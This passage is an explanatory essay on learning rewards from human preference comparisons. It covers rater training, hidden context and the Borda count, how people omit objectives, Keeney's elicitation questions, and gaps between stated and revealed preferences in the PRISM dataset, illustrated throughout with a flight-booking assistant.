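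In the first experiment, participants saw each clip's partial return or regret while they compared 35 to 50 pairs, without being told to use it. This was a proof of concept, because a developer would need to know the reward already to calculate these numbers. In the second, participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities, practised with feedback, and then compared 50 pairs without help. In the third, only the wording of the question changed. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", the partial-return group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

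The researchers then fitted a reward to each group's choices, using the model that the group had been pushed towards. They compared the resulting driving with the driving they got by using the same model on the control group's choices.

| What changed | Pushed towards | Participants (control group) | Choices that fit the model, control → changed | Better learned reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | Partial return | 39 (42) | 48.6% → 75.3% | Yes |
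| Numbers on screen | Regret | 43 (42) | 55.9% → 75.8% | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 (10) | 53.7% → 75.5% | No |
| Training | Regret | 10 (10) | 68.8% → 75.4% | Yes |
| Wording | Partial return | 9 (9) | 54.8% → 65.2% | Yes |
| Wording | Regret | 9 (9) | 69.9% → 68.7% | Yes |

Two follow-ups had 10 people per group. In one, participants trained on the delivery game and then judged clips from a different game set in space. The training carried over for partial return, which fitted 86.3% of choices after training and 60.0% in the control group, but not for regret (72.6% and 72.9%). The learned reward improved in both cases. The other follow-up added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, which separates the quality of a decision from its result. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?", meant to draw attention to where the van ended up, improved the learned reward.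 The question about decision-making gave mixed results.

Training people towards partial return in the original game made their choices fit the model much better, but the learned reward was no better than the control group's. This is an exception to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' conclusion that all the training led to better rewards. The likely reason is the added constant described above. Few of the pairs showed one van reaching the destination early while the other kept driving, so the data couldn't show whether each step should add or subtract points. The results improved when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons of that kind.

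The evidence for rewording is weaker than the table suggests. The regret question didn't significantly change people's choices, so the better reward learned from those choices may be partly due to chance. The researchers judged improvement in the learned rewards by comparing performance curves, without a statistical test. They also discarded the data of 33 of the 60 people in the wording experiment and 19 of the 49 in the training experiment, mostly because those people hadn't shown that they understood the game. A company that hires raters for ordinary work might not be able to exclude so many of them.

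None of this uncovered an unstated objective, because the researchers had taught participants the reward they were working from. Only the way participants turned that reward into answers changed. Those in the partial-return group often gave answers they didn't fully believe in. When asked how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 to 7, they averaged 4.2, compared with 6.3 for the regret group.

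That isn't necessarily a problem. If raters reliably follow a known rule, a developer can work backwards from their answers. But the rule may leave out something the raters care about. If a travel company trained its raters to choose "the ticket with the better price", their choices would fit a price-only model well but contain no information about how much they value refunds. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could check the learned reward against the true one, but a developer in the field can check only whether the choices fit the model, and good training improves the fit whether or not the model is complete.

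### Circumstances that nobody recorded

So far, we have assumed that all the choices come from one person whose wants don't change. Real datasets combine choices made by different people, in different moods and for different purposes, usually without a record of which was which. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the choices but isn't given to the reward model as input. It could be the rater's identity, the day of the week, or the rater's instructions.

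Suppose a different user takes 60% of their flights for holidays and 40% for work, and the assistant doesn't know which is which. The site offers three tickets:

- N costs $300 and is non-refundable.
- R costs $500 and is refundable.
- X costs $600 and is refundable, with no advantage over R.

On holiday trips, the user ranks them N, R, X. Work trips often change at short notice, so for those the user ranks them R, X, N. For simplicity, the user never makes a mistake. If every pair comes up equally often, the mixed record looks like this.

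| Ticket | Chance of beating N | Chance of beating R | Chance of beating X | Average against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| R | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| X | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard fitting ranks options by the last column if every pair is equally likely to come up, data are unlimited and the reward model can give each option any score. This ranking is in effect the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate a point for every rival a voter ranks below it. So R gets the highest score, although the user prefers N to R on most trips. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these numbers gives N a score of 0, R about 0.31 and X about −1.24. The fitted model predicts that the user will choose R over N 58% of the time, but the real figure is 40%.

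R ranks above N only because the comparisons include ticket X, which the user would never buy when R is available. Without X, N wins 60% of the comparisons with R. Including X helps R because R beats X on every trip, while N beats X only on holidays. A developer could therefore reverse the system's recommendation by adding a bad option to the comparisons, even though the user's preferences stay the same. Neither ranking is really right, because the user wants N for holidays and R for work, and one list of scores can't express that.

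Comparisons also don't record how much each choice matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college and learns from their feedback. Most of the students come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Suppose that 80% are in this group, and that including the information makes each of them worse off by 1 unit and each of the other students better off by 20. On average, including it benefits students by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units each. But 80% of the comparisons go against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The comparisons would be the same if the information made each of the poorer students better off by 200 units.

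Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any fixed procedure that computes scores from comparisons alone will, in some cases, rank options differently from their average value, even with unlimited data. The fitted ranking does match the average if the hidden circumstances add the same kind of random variation to each option independently. That would cover ordinary slips of judgement, but not trip purposes, which raise the value of refundable tickets and lower that of cheap ones.

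Whether a system should follow average value is a separate question. If it does, a small group with extreme preferences could outweigh everyone else. The Borda count limits that influence, but voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, and so can raters who know how a developer will use their answers.

Hidden context can also lie in the working conditions of the raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged stress may change which answers people reward. A developer would then be fitting the average, over all the states that raters were in, of

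P(A over B, given the rater's state)

A large dataset removes most of the effect if raters' good and bad days balance out, but not if most raters work under strain for months. In that case, checking whether raters agree with one another won't reveal the problem, because they share it. This is still a hypothesis, though there is a plan for testing it. Most public evidence of strain is about people who moderate harmful content, and much less is about people who compare chatbot answers.

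A developer can at least look for signs that something is missing. Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models that give each answer a range of scores in place of a single number. In one version, each answer has a mean score μ and a spread σ, and

P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic one. A wide spread suggests that the answer's value depends on something outside the data.

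They tested this on a public dataset from Anthropic in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. Mixing the two sets makes the rater's instructions a hidden context. The answers themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpful data and 0.77 for the harmless data, but only 0.53 for the mixture, so the method detected the mixture without labels.

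The mixture also had practical consequences. The researchers took prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer and checked how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. A standard reward model trained on the mixture did so 25.1% of the time. They then trained a second version of their method, which assigns probabilities to a set of possible scores for each answer, and judged each answer by the low end of its range. This lowered the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on ordinary questions of helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

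Judging by the low end means being cautious about answers on which the data conflict. It works here because an answer that one group of raters would hate is often one to avoid. For the traveller, a wide spread on ticket N would show that the ticket's value depends on something, but the assistant would have to ask to learn that it depends on whether the trip is for work.

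## Why people omit objectives, and questions that recover them

The flight assistant could ask the user what matters in a flight. This is a goal question, a structured question whose answer names an objective or constraint instead of picking an output. The user might answer "a low fare" and believe that this covers everything. In experiments, business students who answered similar questions typically left out about half of what they cared about, even for decisions far more important than a flight. The right follow-up question depends on why the user left something out.

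### Four reasons for an omission

People omit some objectives because they seem too obvious to mention. A user booking a flight to a meeting wants to land before it starts, but would never think to tell a travel agent so. Asking "Anything else?" won't reveal this objective, because the user assumes that the assistant already knows it. Asking "What kind of ticket would you refuse even if it fit everything you've told me?" might reveal it.

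People omit other objectives because they don't come to mind. The user lost $400 on a cancelled trip last year and cares about refunds, but is thinking about fares. The user needs a cue, such as a question about what could go wrong between booking and departure, or a list of what matters to other travellers. Programmers in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) received such cues from an AI assistant that asked them about design choices. One said that without the questions they would "miss at least 5" of their decisions.

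An objective can also be hard to put into words. The user dislikes some connections but can't say what they have in common. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (2025) gives flight itineraries as an example of a choice where people can't quickly and accurately state their preferences. According to *Supporting AI-Augmented Meta-Decision Making with InDecision* (2025), people often learn their own criteria only by comparing concrete options. The assistant could show two itineraries and ask what makes one of them worse. The user might notice that the bad connections all involve going through security twice. A preference comparison would use the same two itineraries but record only which one the user chose.

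Finally, the user may not have formed the objective yet. For example, they may never have considered whether they would accept a longer route to reduce emissions. The assistant can describe the consequences, such as three more hours of travel for half the emissions, and the user may form a view while answering, though that view might depend on how the assistant described them.

People sometimes omit objectives on purpose. In *Why This and Not That?* (2026), participants explained why they had covered some things and not others in conversations about decisions such as moving to a new city, and 27.6% of their explanations were that they had deliberately put some things first. People also hide objectives. An employee whose employer pays for the ticket may prefer an airline for its frequent-flyer points, and better questions won't necessarily get the employee to admit it.

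### Preferences that form during the answer

An unstated objective may not fully exist before someone asks about it. The psychologist Paul Slovic argues in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often construct their preferences while they express them. His main evidence is that two ways of asking the same question can produce opposite answers.

Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people pairs of bets like this one on a Las Vegas casino floor, with chips worth 25 cents each.

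| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 11 in 12, wins 12 chips | 1 in 12, loses 24 chips | +9 chips |
| Long shot | 2 in 12, wins 79 chips | 10 in 12, loses 5 chips | +9 chips |

People chose the two bets about equally often. But when they named the lowest price they would accept for each bet, they asked more for the long shot about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safe bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot. A likely explanation is that when people set a price, they start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it down enough, whereas when they choose, they pay more attention to the odds.

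The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the psychologists' experiments were flawed. They listed 13 criticisms and possible artefacts and designed new experiments to deal with them, but still found the reversals. Other economists eventually eliminated the reversals in markets where people traded repeatedly, received feedback and paid heavily for being inconsistent.

The same thing happens without gambling. When people chose between two road safety programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Judging by their answers, only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. Slovic and his colleagues concluded that the more important attribute carries more weight when people choose between options than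 when they match one option to another.

The assistant could ask "Which of these two tickets would you buy?" or "How much cheaper would the non-refundable ticket have to be?" Answers to the two questions might imply different weights on refunds. Slovic doesn't assume that the choice shows the true preference and that the price is mistaken, and there may be no exact weight to uncover.

This evidence is mostly about weights, though. The bettors surely wanted money before anyone asked them about chips, and the experiments described every attribute. So the user may well have cared about refunds all along and come up with the $300 figure only when the assistant asked for one. Slovic also limits his claim to decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. A weekly commuter probably has firmer views about refunds than someone booking their first flight in ten years. But Simon et al.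 (2008) note that people are often unsure of their preferences and change them while deciding.

If a question partly creates its answer, the person who writes the question is partly responsible for that answer. Slovic and two co-authors compared a survey designer to an architect who helps people build a value they can defend, rather than an archaeologist who digs one up. Slovic also discusses the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument that a doctor who explains treatments to a patient is helping to construct the patient's preferences, and should do so consciously but without taking over. The flight assistant is in a similar position. It could ask about refunds in more than one way, show the user any conflict between the answers, and let the user resolve it.

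### How much people leave out

In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) used the same four-step procedure in three studies of how well people can list their own objectives.

1. Participants wrote down every objective that mattered to them in a particular decision.
2. They read a master list of about 30 possible objectives and ticked those that were relevant to them.
3. They matched the items on their own list to the ones they had ticked. Any ticked item without a match counted as missed.
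4. They ranked or rated the importance of the ticked items.

In the first study, MBA students imagined choosing a business school, a decision they had all made recently. The 62 students who completed the task correctly listed 7.4 objectives on average, then ticked 13.6 on the master list. Of these students, 71% had failed to list at least one objective they later ranked in their top five, and one in ten had missed their most important objective.

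The second study repeated this with executive MBA students. The third was about a decision students were still making, the choice of a summer internship. They had a week to think about it, with a reminder halfway through and encouragement to consult other people.

| Decision | People | Objectives ticked | Listed unaided | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business school (full-time MBA) | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
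| Business school (executive MBA) | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The 6.0 in the top row is lower than the 7.4 objectives that students wrote down, mainly because an average of 1.8 of those matched nothing on the master list. If we count the unmatched ones too, students missed about half of their objectives.

Students considered the objectives they had missed nearly as important as those they had listed themselves. The internship students rated their listed objectives 7.4 out of 9 on average and their missed ones 6.8. Among the executive students' top ten objectives, the average rank was 5.1 for listed ones and 5.8 for missed ones, where 1 is the most important.

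A case at a company gave a similar result. The disc-drive maker Seagate had bought about a dozen software firms and wanted to combine them into one company, Seagate Software. Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst who co-wrote the paper, interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each. He asked about their hopes for the company, then prompted them with topics they had barely covered, such as customers and society. Afterwards he sent each executive a written list to correct and extend. Together they named 39 specific objectives, but the average executive named only 14, or 36%, and just one named more than half.

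When Keeney presented the combined list, the managers agreed that it represented what the company wanted. But a head of sales might reasonably leave employee benefits to someone else, and it is easy to agree with a colleague's sensible goal in a meeting. The case is therefore better evidence that no single person can speak for an organisation than that each executive forgot 25 personal objectives. This matters when the principal is a company and a developer has interviewed only one manager.

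### Whether the list supplied the answers

A long list of worthy goals could lead people to tick some they don't really care about. For example, an intern might tick "Allows me to meet interesting people" because it sounds like something an intern ought to want. Bond and colleagues considered several versions of this objection.

The students probably didn't tick extra items to look thorough, because their answers were anonymous and they didn't give those items low ratings later. The executive students ranked their objectives about a week after seeing the master list, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. They did worse than the students who ranked theirs immediately, and 35% of them had missed their most important objective.

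In the internship study, Bond and colleagues also added two items to each student's personal list before the final rating. One was a bogus objective that nobody had mentioned, "allows me to mentor other employees". The other was a baseline from the master list that only five students had ticked, "helps me improve my communication skills". The bogus item received an average rating of 2.9 out of 9 and the baseline 4.7, both well below the 6.8 for missed objectives, so the students were not simply approving everything they were shown.

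These checks address careless ticking and showing off, but they do less to rule out the possibility that a student formed an objective only when reading it. A student who had never thought about meeting senior managers could decide on the spot that it mattered and still rate it highly five days later. The baseline comparison doesn't help, because most students had already declined to tick that item.

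*Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) provides better evidence from an experiment with 295 MBA students. Before showing any master list, the researchers told some of the students that people usually miss more than half of their objectives, and asked them to think again. These students added about three more on average, and rated the additions as highly as their original ones. They hadn't seen a list, so they must have recalled the extra objectives or worked them out themselves. So people do omit objectives that matter to them, although a master list may exaggerate how many.

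The proportion missed also depends on how finely the list divides objectives. The internship list had separate entries for a better résumé, a well-known company, a prestigious position and better chances of a full-time job, all of which someone might sum up as "good for my career". Students could match one general objective to several entries, which reduces this effect. Bond and colleagues thought students were, if anything, too generous in matching. One student, for example, matched "provides an enjoyable environment" to making good networking contacts.

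Bond and colleagues had no direct evidence that the omissions led to worse decisions. A student may choose the right internship without being able to list the reasons, but an AI system that has only the student's list is less able to identify the right one.

### Thinking too narrowly or too briefly

To find out why people miss objectives, Bond and colleagues asked 94 students to list what mattered to them in buying a poster for their room. The students then saw a list of 36 possible objectives and explained why they had missed some. Of the 78 usable explanations, 49% described thinking that was too narrow, such as "got too focused and closed my mind around only a few things", and 36% described thinking that was too shallow, meaning they hadn't put in enough thought. Only 6% said they couldn't put objectives into words. But people often misjudge why they failed to think of something, and few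 people struggle to describe what they want in a poster.

Bond and colleagues also looked for narrow thinking in their 2008 data. They divided each master list into four categories and ranked each person's categories by how many objectives that person had listed in them. In the business school study, people listed an average of 2.60 objectives in their fullest category and 0.58 in their emptiest. Bond and colleagues would have expected 1.84 and 1.36 if categories made no difference.

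That comparison is misleading because sorting by the count guarantees a gap. If we draw six items at random from fourteen, divided into groups of four, four, three and three, on average about 2.5 will come from the group with the most items drawn and about 0.6 from the group with the fewest. The students' results were close to these figures, so this analysis gives little support to the idea that people get stuck in one category.

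The experiments on remedies are more informative. Showing people category names and sample objectives should help those who think too narrowly, and urging people to continue should help those who stop too soon.

Twenty doctoral students listed an average of 7.25 objectives for choosing a dissertation topic, then tried again under headings such as "personal objectives after graduating" and added an average of 4.5 more. This raised the number of relevant objectives they found without the master list by about 30%. But everyone received both the headings and a second attempt, so either could have caused the increase.

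To separate the two, Bond and colleagues gave 158 MBA students one attempt each, with one of three forms.

| Form | Objectives listed | Missed on the master list |
|---|---|---|
| Blank lines | 9.2 | 7.9 |
| Four sample objectives, then blank lines | 10.5 (adjusted for the samples) | 10.8 |
| Blank lines under five category headings | 12.7 | 7.9 |

Sample objectives didn't significantly increase the number that students listed, and students who saw them missed about three more than students who didn't. Psychologists have found a similar effect in memory tests, where seeing part of a list can make it harder to recall the rest. Three of the four samples were about reputation or rankings, which may have drawn attention away from other kinds of objectives. Headings made the lists longer because students split their objectives into finer parts, but they missed just as many.

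The experiment with 295 students tested six ways of asking for more objectives. Students first listed an average of 6.4 objectives for an internship, then tried again with different instructions. The "warning" was a message that people typically miss more than half of their objectives, that the missing ones are just as important, and that most people can find more with a little effort.

| Instruction | Average number added | Students who added at least one |
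|---|---|---|
| Review the list and add any that are missing | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, then add any | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, then add any under four category headings | 3.56 | 81% |

The warning had by far the largest effect, multiplying the number of additions by five. A target of nine raised that number further, to about three quarters of the number on the original list. Adding headings to the warning produced less than one extra objective, a difference that could be due to chance. The students could evidently think of more objectives but saw no reason to look for them, which fits shallow thinking better than narrow thinking.

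No group was given a target without the warning, so the experiment doesn't show how well a target works by itself. The results also count additions, and the experiment with category headings showed that a longer list isn't always more complete. The importance ratings are the best check for padding. Across all the groups, students rated their additions 7.23 out of 9 and their original objectives 7.28.

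Bond and colleagues recommend that people first write a list alone, then try to double it, then consider categories, and consult a ready-made list only at the end. If the flight assistant asked "Is there anything else?", the question would be much like the instruction that produced 0.55 additions. The assistant would do better to explain that most people miss several things that matter to them, and to ask for three more. Showing the user a few examples first could make the answer worse.

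### Keeney's questions, applied to a flight

Keeney had developed a more varied set of questions well before these experiments. In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, an article for MIT Sloan Management Review, he observes that people usually start with the available options and then ask how to judge them. He calls this alternative-focused thinking. In value-focused thinking, people work out what they want before they look at the options. For example, people who design air pollution standards tend to compare options by the concentration of each pollutant. Asking the people affected what they value brings up health, visibility and jobs.

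Preference comparisons are alternative-focused in this sense, because raters react only to the outputs they see. Keeney's questions also use options, but to prompt people to name their objectives. A LessWrong summary of his 1992 book, *Value-Focused Thinking*, describes the main questions. The flight assistant could use them as follows, with plausible answers from this user.

1. **Make a wish list.** "If price and timetables were no obstacle, what would your trip be like?" The user would fly direct, arrive the evening before the meeting and sleep well. This question can reach wishes that the user left out because they assumed no airline could grant them, a kind of omission that researchers have also built algorithms to find. In later work, as the Alliance for Decision Education's *Your Decisions, Llama-Powered Cement Mixers, and the Lever to Ultimate Freedom* explains, Keeney advises people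 to write down whatever comes readily to mind and then try to double the list.
2. **Imagine very good and very bad options.** "Describe a cheap ticket that you would hate to find in your inbox, and say what is wrong with it." The user describes one that lands an hour after the meeting starts, and another to an airport two hours from the city. Both objectives had seemed too obvious to mention.
3. **Look for shortcomings in the present situation.** "What annoyed you about your last few trips?" The user remembers paying $70 for a bag on a fare that had looked like a bargain.
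4. **Consider consequences.** "What could happen after you book that would make you regret this ticket?" The client might move the meeting, and the user would lose the fare. This is the first mention of refunds.
5. **Take other people's perspectives.** "Who else is affected by this booking, and what would they want?" The employer wants receipts and may have rules about which tickets it will reimburse. The user's partner would rather not be woken at two in the morning.
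6. **Ask why each objective matters.** "Why do you want to be able to get a refund?" The user explains that work trips often change at short notice, and that they don't want to waste money.

After the last answer, the assistant knows to check whether a trip is for work before it ranks the tickets.

Asking why an objective matters shows whether it is a means objective, which matters because it helps to achieve something else, or a fundamental objective, which matters for its own sake in the decision at hand. The same goal can be a means for one person and fundamental for another. Bond and colleagues point out that one student may want to learn more only to earn a higher salary, while another enjoys knowing things.

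Suppose the user wants refundable tickets only to avoid losing money. The option of a refund is then worth the fare multiplied by the chance of cancelling. A user who cancels half of their trips should pay up to $300 extra for a refundable $600 ticket, which matches the weight of 3 assumed so far. On a $200 ticket, the same user should pay only up to $100 extra. A system that learned a fixed weight of 3 from $600 tickets would overpay for refunds on cheaper tickets and underpay on more expensive ones.

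A reward that includes both a means and its end can also count one benefit twice. JPT's *Asset Management* gives the example of an oil pipeline, where operating accidents matter because they kill people, cost money and damage the environment. Someone who scores a plan on accidents and on all of those harms counts the harms twice.

The same mistake is easy to make with flights. Suppose the user cancels one trip in four, and the assistant compares a $400 non-refundable ticket with a $600 refundable one. The refundable ticket costs $450 on average, because the user gets the money back a quarter of the time. That is $50 more than the non-refundable ticket, or 0.5 less in reward. If the assistant then adds 3 points for refundability, the refundable ticket scores 2.5 higher, but only because the assistant has counted the refund twice, once in the average cost and again in the added points.

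If the user also wants to be free to change plans without worrying, that freedom is a fundamental objective and deserves its own weight. The assistant has to ask, because users with and without this objective would both have said they wanted a refundable ticket.

The chain of reasons needs a stopping point. The user wants to arrive on time to attend the meeting, attend the meeting to win a contract, and win the contract to keep a job. According to the LessWrong summary, Keeney's test is that the options under consideration should affect a fundamental objective, and that the decision should include all the tools for influencing it. Keeping the job fails this test because most of what affects it has nothing to do with flights. Arriving on time and rested passes, at least roughly. Going one step further is sometimes useful, since the user might be able to win the contract over a video call.

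These questions don't always work. Marketing researchers use a similar method called laddering, in which an interviewer asks customers about the values behind their choices. *A Two-step Approach for Interest Estimation from Gaze Behavior* notes that the results depend strongly on the interviewer. Keeney himself interviewed the Seagate executives, with prompts and time for corrections, and most of them still named fewer than half of the objectives on the combined list. A master list starts with other people's answers, which can fill some of the gaps.

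Language models can also draft such a list, and some systems use them to conduct the whole interview. In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, Simon and Siebert compared objectives written by language models with sets that professional decision analysts built for six published cases. Most of the models' objectives were reasonable individually, but the sets left out important objectives and repeated others. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, according to INFORMS's *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality*, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

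Once the user has named refundability, the assistant knows which feature was missing but not how much it matters, or whether it is an objective or a constraint. It could ask whether the user would accept a non-refundable ticket that was $500 cheaper. If the employer never reimburses such tickets, the user will probably refuse at any price. Otherwise the assistant can go back to comparisons, using pairs of tickets that differ in their refund terms.

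## How far stated preferences differ from choices

Another traveller tells the assistant that being able to get a refund matters more than the price, but over the past year has taken the non-refundable ticket whenever it was more than about $50 cheaper. If each $100 saved is worth 1, those choices imply that a refund is worth only about 0.5. Either the statement or the choices could mislead the assistant about what the traveller wants. Researchers have recently started to measure how far stated preferences differ from choices when people use AI systems.

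### Revealed preference in economics

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumers that relied on their purchases, without asking them what they preferred or making claims about their minds. If a shopper buys bundle A when bundle B costs no more, the purchase reveals a preference for A over B. The theory also requires consistent choices, so if the shopper buys B at another time, A must have cost more than B at that day's prices.

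Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that a choice reveals a preference only if people choose what they prefer, and that choices alone can't show whether they do. People also follow rules. In an example Sen published later, a guest likes apples but is too polite to take the last one, so the guest takes an apple when there are two in the bowl but not when there is one. By the usual test of consistency, the guest has contradictory preferences, because adding a second apple shouldn't make an apple better than nothing.

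*How Are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi, Laibson and Madrian, 2008) lists five signs that a choice may be a poor guide to a person's actual interests: the person accepts a default, the choice is complex, they have little experience of it, someone is marketing to them, or the costs and benefits come at different times. A traveller who has never had to cancel a trip, chooses among a hundred fares and pays now for protection later meets at least three of these conditions.

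### What PRISM recorded

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, collected stated preferences and ratings from the same people. They call the ratings "contextual preferences" rather than "revealed preferences" because economists use "revealed preference" for a set of assumptions that turn choices into preferences. In late 2023, they recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. The task had three parts and took 70 minutes on average.

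1. **A survey.** Participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to show how far they agreed with statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses". The eight statements covered factuality, helpfulness, fluency, safety, creativity, diversity of viewpoints, reflecting the participant's values, and personalisation. Participants also described in their own words how an AI should behave, which gives researchers material for written principles.
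2. **Conversations.** Most participants held six: two about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four language models, out of 21, answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100.
3. **Reasons.** After each conversation, participants rated how well their favourite first answer had done on seven of the attributes, and how much each had mattered in choosing it. Personalisation dropped out, because none of the models was personalised.

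The two sets of ratings in the third part correlated strongly with each other, except on safety, but only weakly with the survey. Kirk and colleagues thought the topics, the models or the task design might explain this.

### What people rewarded in an answer

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used PRISM to study that weak link more closely. They analysed 29,347 first answers, rated by 1,396 people, and compared only answers that the same person had received to the same message. A generous rater or an easy question raises all four ratings together, so neither affects the comparison. Their model was

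rating = level for this conversation + Σ (weight × feature) + effect of the model that wrote it + effect of its position on the screen + noise

A program computed twelve features from the text of each answer. Seven were stand-ins for the attributes in the survey, and the other five were not mentioned in it. Each weight below is the number of rating points associated with an increase of one standard deviation in that feature, a typical difference between answers in the same conversation.

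| Feature of the answer | Attribute it stands in for | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | +5.56 |
| Similarity in meaning to the user's message | Helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Refusals and phrases like "as an AI" | None | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | None | +1.93 |
| Absence of cut-off or repetitive text | Fluency | +1.58 |
| Phrases like "on the other hand" | Diversity of viewpoints | +0.65 |
| Cautions and caveats | Safety | +0.05 |
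| Numbers and capitalised words | Factuality | −0.51 |

The strongest feature was length, which nobody had asked about. Longer answers usually contain more information, so the table doesn't show that people wanted more words for their own sake. The effect was also modest compared with the typical gap of 52 points between a participant's best and worst answers in a conversation. All twelve features, together with the model and the screen position, explained only about a quarter of the variation in ratings within conversations. The models in PRISM were also told to keep to 50 words, so a preference for 80 words over 40 may not extend to 800 over 400.

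### Perceived attributes and features of the text

If people know what they want, someone who says that creativity matters should reward creative answers more than other people do. Chen and colleagues tested this by letting each weight vary with the person's stated priority:

weight for this person = average weight + γ × stated priority

The researchers measured each priority relative to the person's other priorities, because some people move every slider to the right. A positive γ means that statements and ratings agree. Averaged over the seven stand-ins, γ was 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.25). By this measure, people's stated priorities were of almost no use in predicting what they would reward.

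The gap between stated preferences and choices came partly from the textual features used as stand-ins for attributes such as factuality. Participants didn't find answers full of numbers and capitalised words noticeably more factual, but they did find longer answers more factual. They found answers with lists more helpful and more creative, and answers with refusal phrases less so. Length is a textual feature that goes with perceived factuality, so a user who asks for "informative" answers and then rewards long ones may be consistent.

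Chen and colleagues measured the attributes in two other ways. The first combined all twelve features, weighted to predict what participants perceived. The second was based on other participants' opinions of the model that had written the answer, without using the text itself. If those participants had found a model's answers creative, every answer from that model counted as fairly creative.

| Measure of the attribute | Average γ |
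|---|---|
| A single textual stand-in | 0.08 |
| A blend of textual features | 0.42 |
| Other people's perceptions of the model | 0.93 |

By the last measure, people tended to reward what they had said they valued. The link was also specific to the matching attribute, since the average fell to −0.06 when the researchers paired each priority with the wrong one, such as safety with creativity.

Even so, 0.93 is less than one point on a 100-point scale, for a person one standard deviation above average in a priority and a model one standard deviation above average in the matching attribute. Opinions averaged over many people are also less noisy than a count of capital letters, which could account for some of the improvement. Models that people liked on one attribute tended to do well on all of them (average correlation 0.92), which makes it hard to tell the attributes apart.

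More specific statements were more informative. Participants wrote comments after each conversation, and some asked for shorter or longer answers. Those who asked for shorter ones gave length less weight in their other conversations. For someone who asked every time, the estimated reduction was 6.16 points, enough to cancel the average preference for length. The link held when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations, but comments on a conversation didn't predict how much length had counted in that same conversation. The program that searched the comments found only about a fifth of such requests, and it found requests for shorter answers from 7% of participants.

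These links did little to help predict people's choices. A simple model with no personal information correctly ordered 65.8% of pairs of answers in conversations it hadn't seen. Adding the survey sliders changed this by between −0.23 and +0.02 percentage points, depending on the method, and adding the comments about length and formatting raised it by 0.13 points. Using a more flexible model, still without personal information, raised it by 1.11 points.

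### Urgent emails and kidney patients

The PRISM survey couldn't have revealed a preference for length because it had no slider for length. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) studied choices between emails that varied only in attributes they later asked participants about. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 write an email scenario for each of the 16 combinations of four yes-or-no attributes, then checked the scenarios. The attributes were whether the email was urgent, whether it would take much effort to answer, whether the sender was important, and whether the request was routine. Fifty people who handle email at work each saw 15 pairs and chose the email in each pair for which they would rather have an AI draft the reply. They then ranked the four attributes by importance.

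Lai and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model to turn the 750 choices into a score for each email. The scores had a correlation of 0.597 with effort and about zero with urgency, even though urgency came first in the rankings.

The paper's phrase "complete preference inversion" is too strong, because participants considered urgency and effort almost equally important (their average ranks were 2.06 and 2.18). They overrated urgency but didn't overlook effort. An average effect of zero can also result from opposite effects that cancel out. Participants seemed keener on help with urgent emails when the request was routine than when it was new, although 16 emails are too few to establish this. A person who wants help with urgent emails only if the reply is simple could reasonably rank urgency first.

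The reasons people gave also depended on when they gave them. Participants mentioned urgency in 20% of the explanations they wrote straight after a choice and in 66% of those they wrote at the end. Lai and colleagues suggest that stressful emails are easier to remember, and that wanting help with a deadline sounds more professional than wanting to avoid hard work. However, participants also gave nearly three times as many reasons per explanation at the end, which could account for much of the increase.

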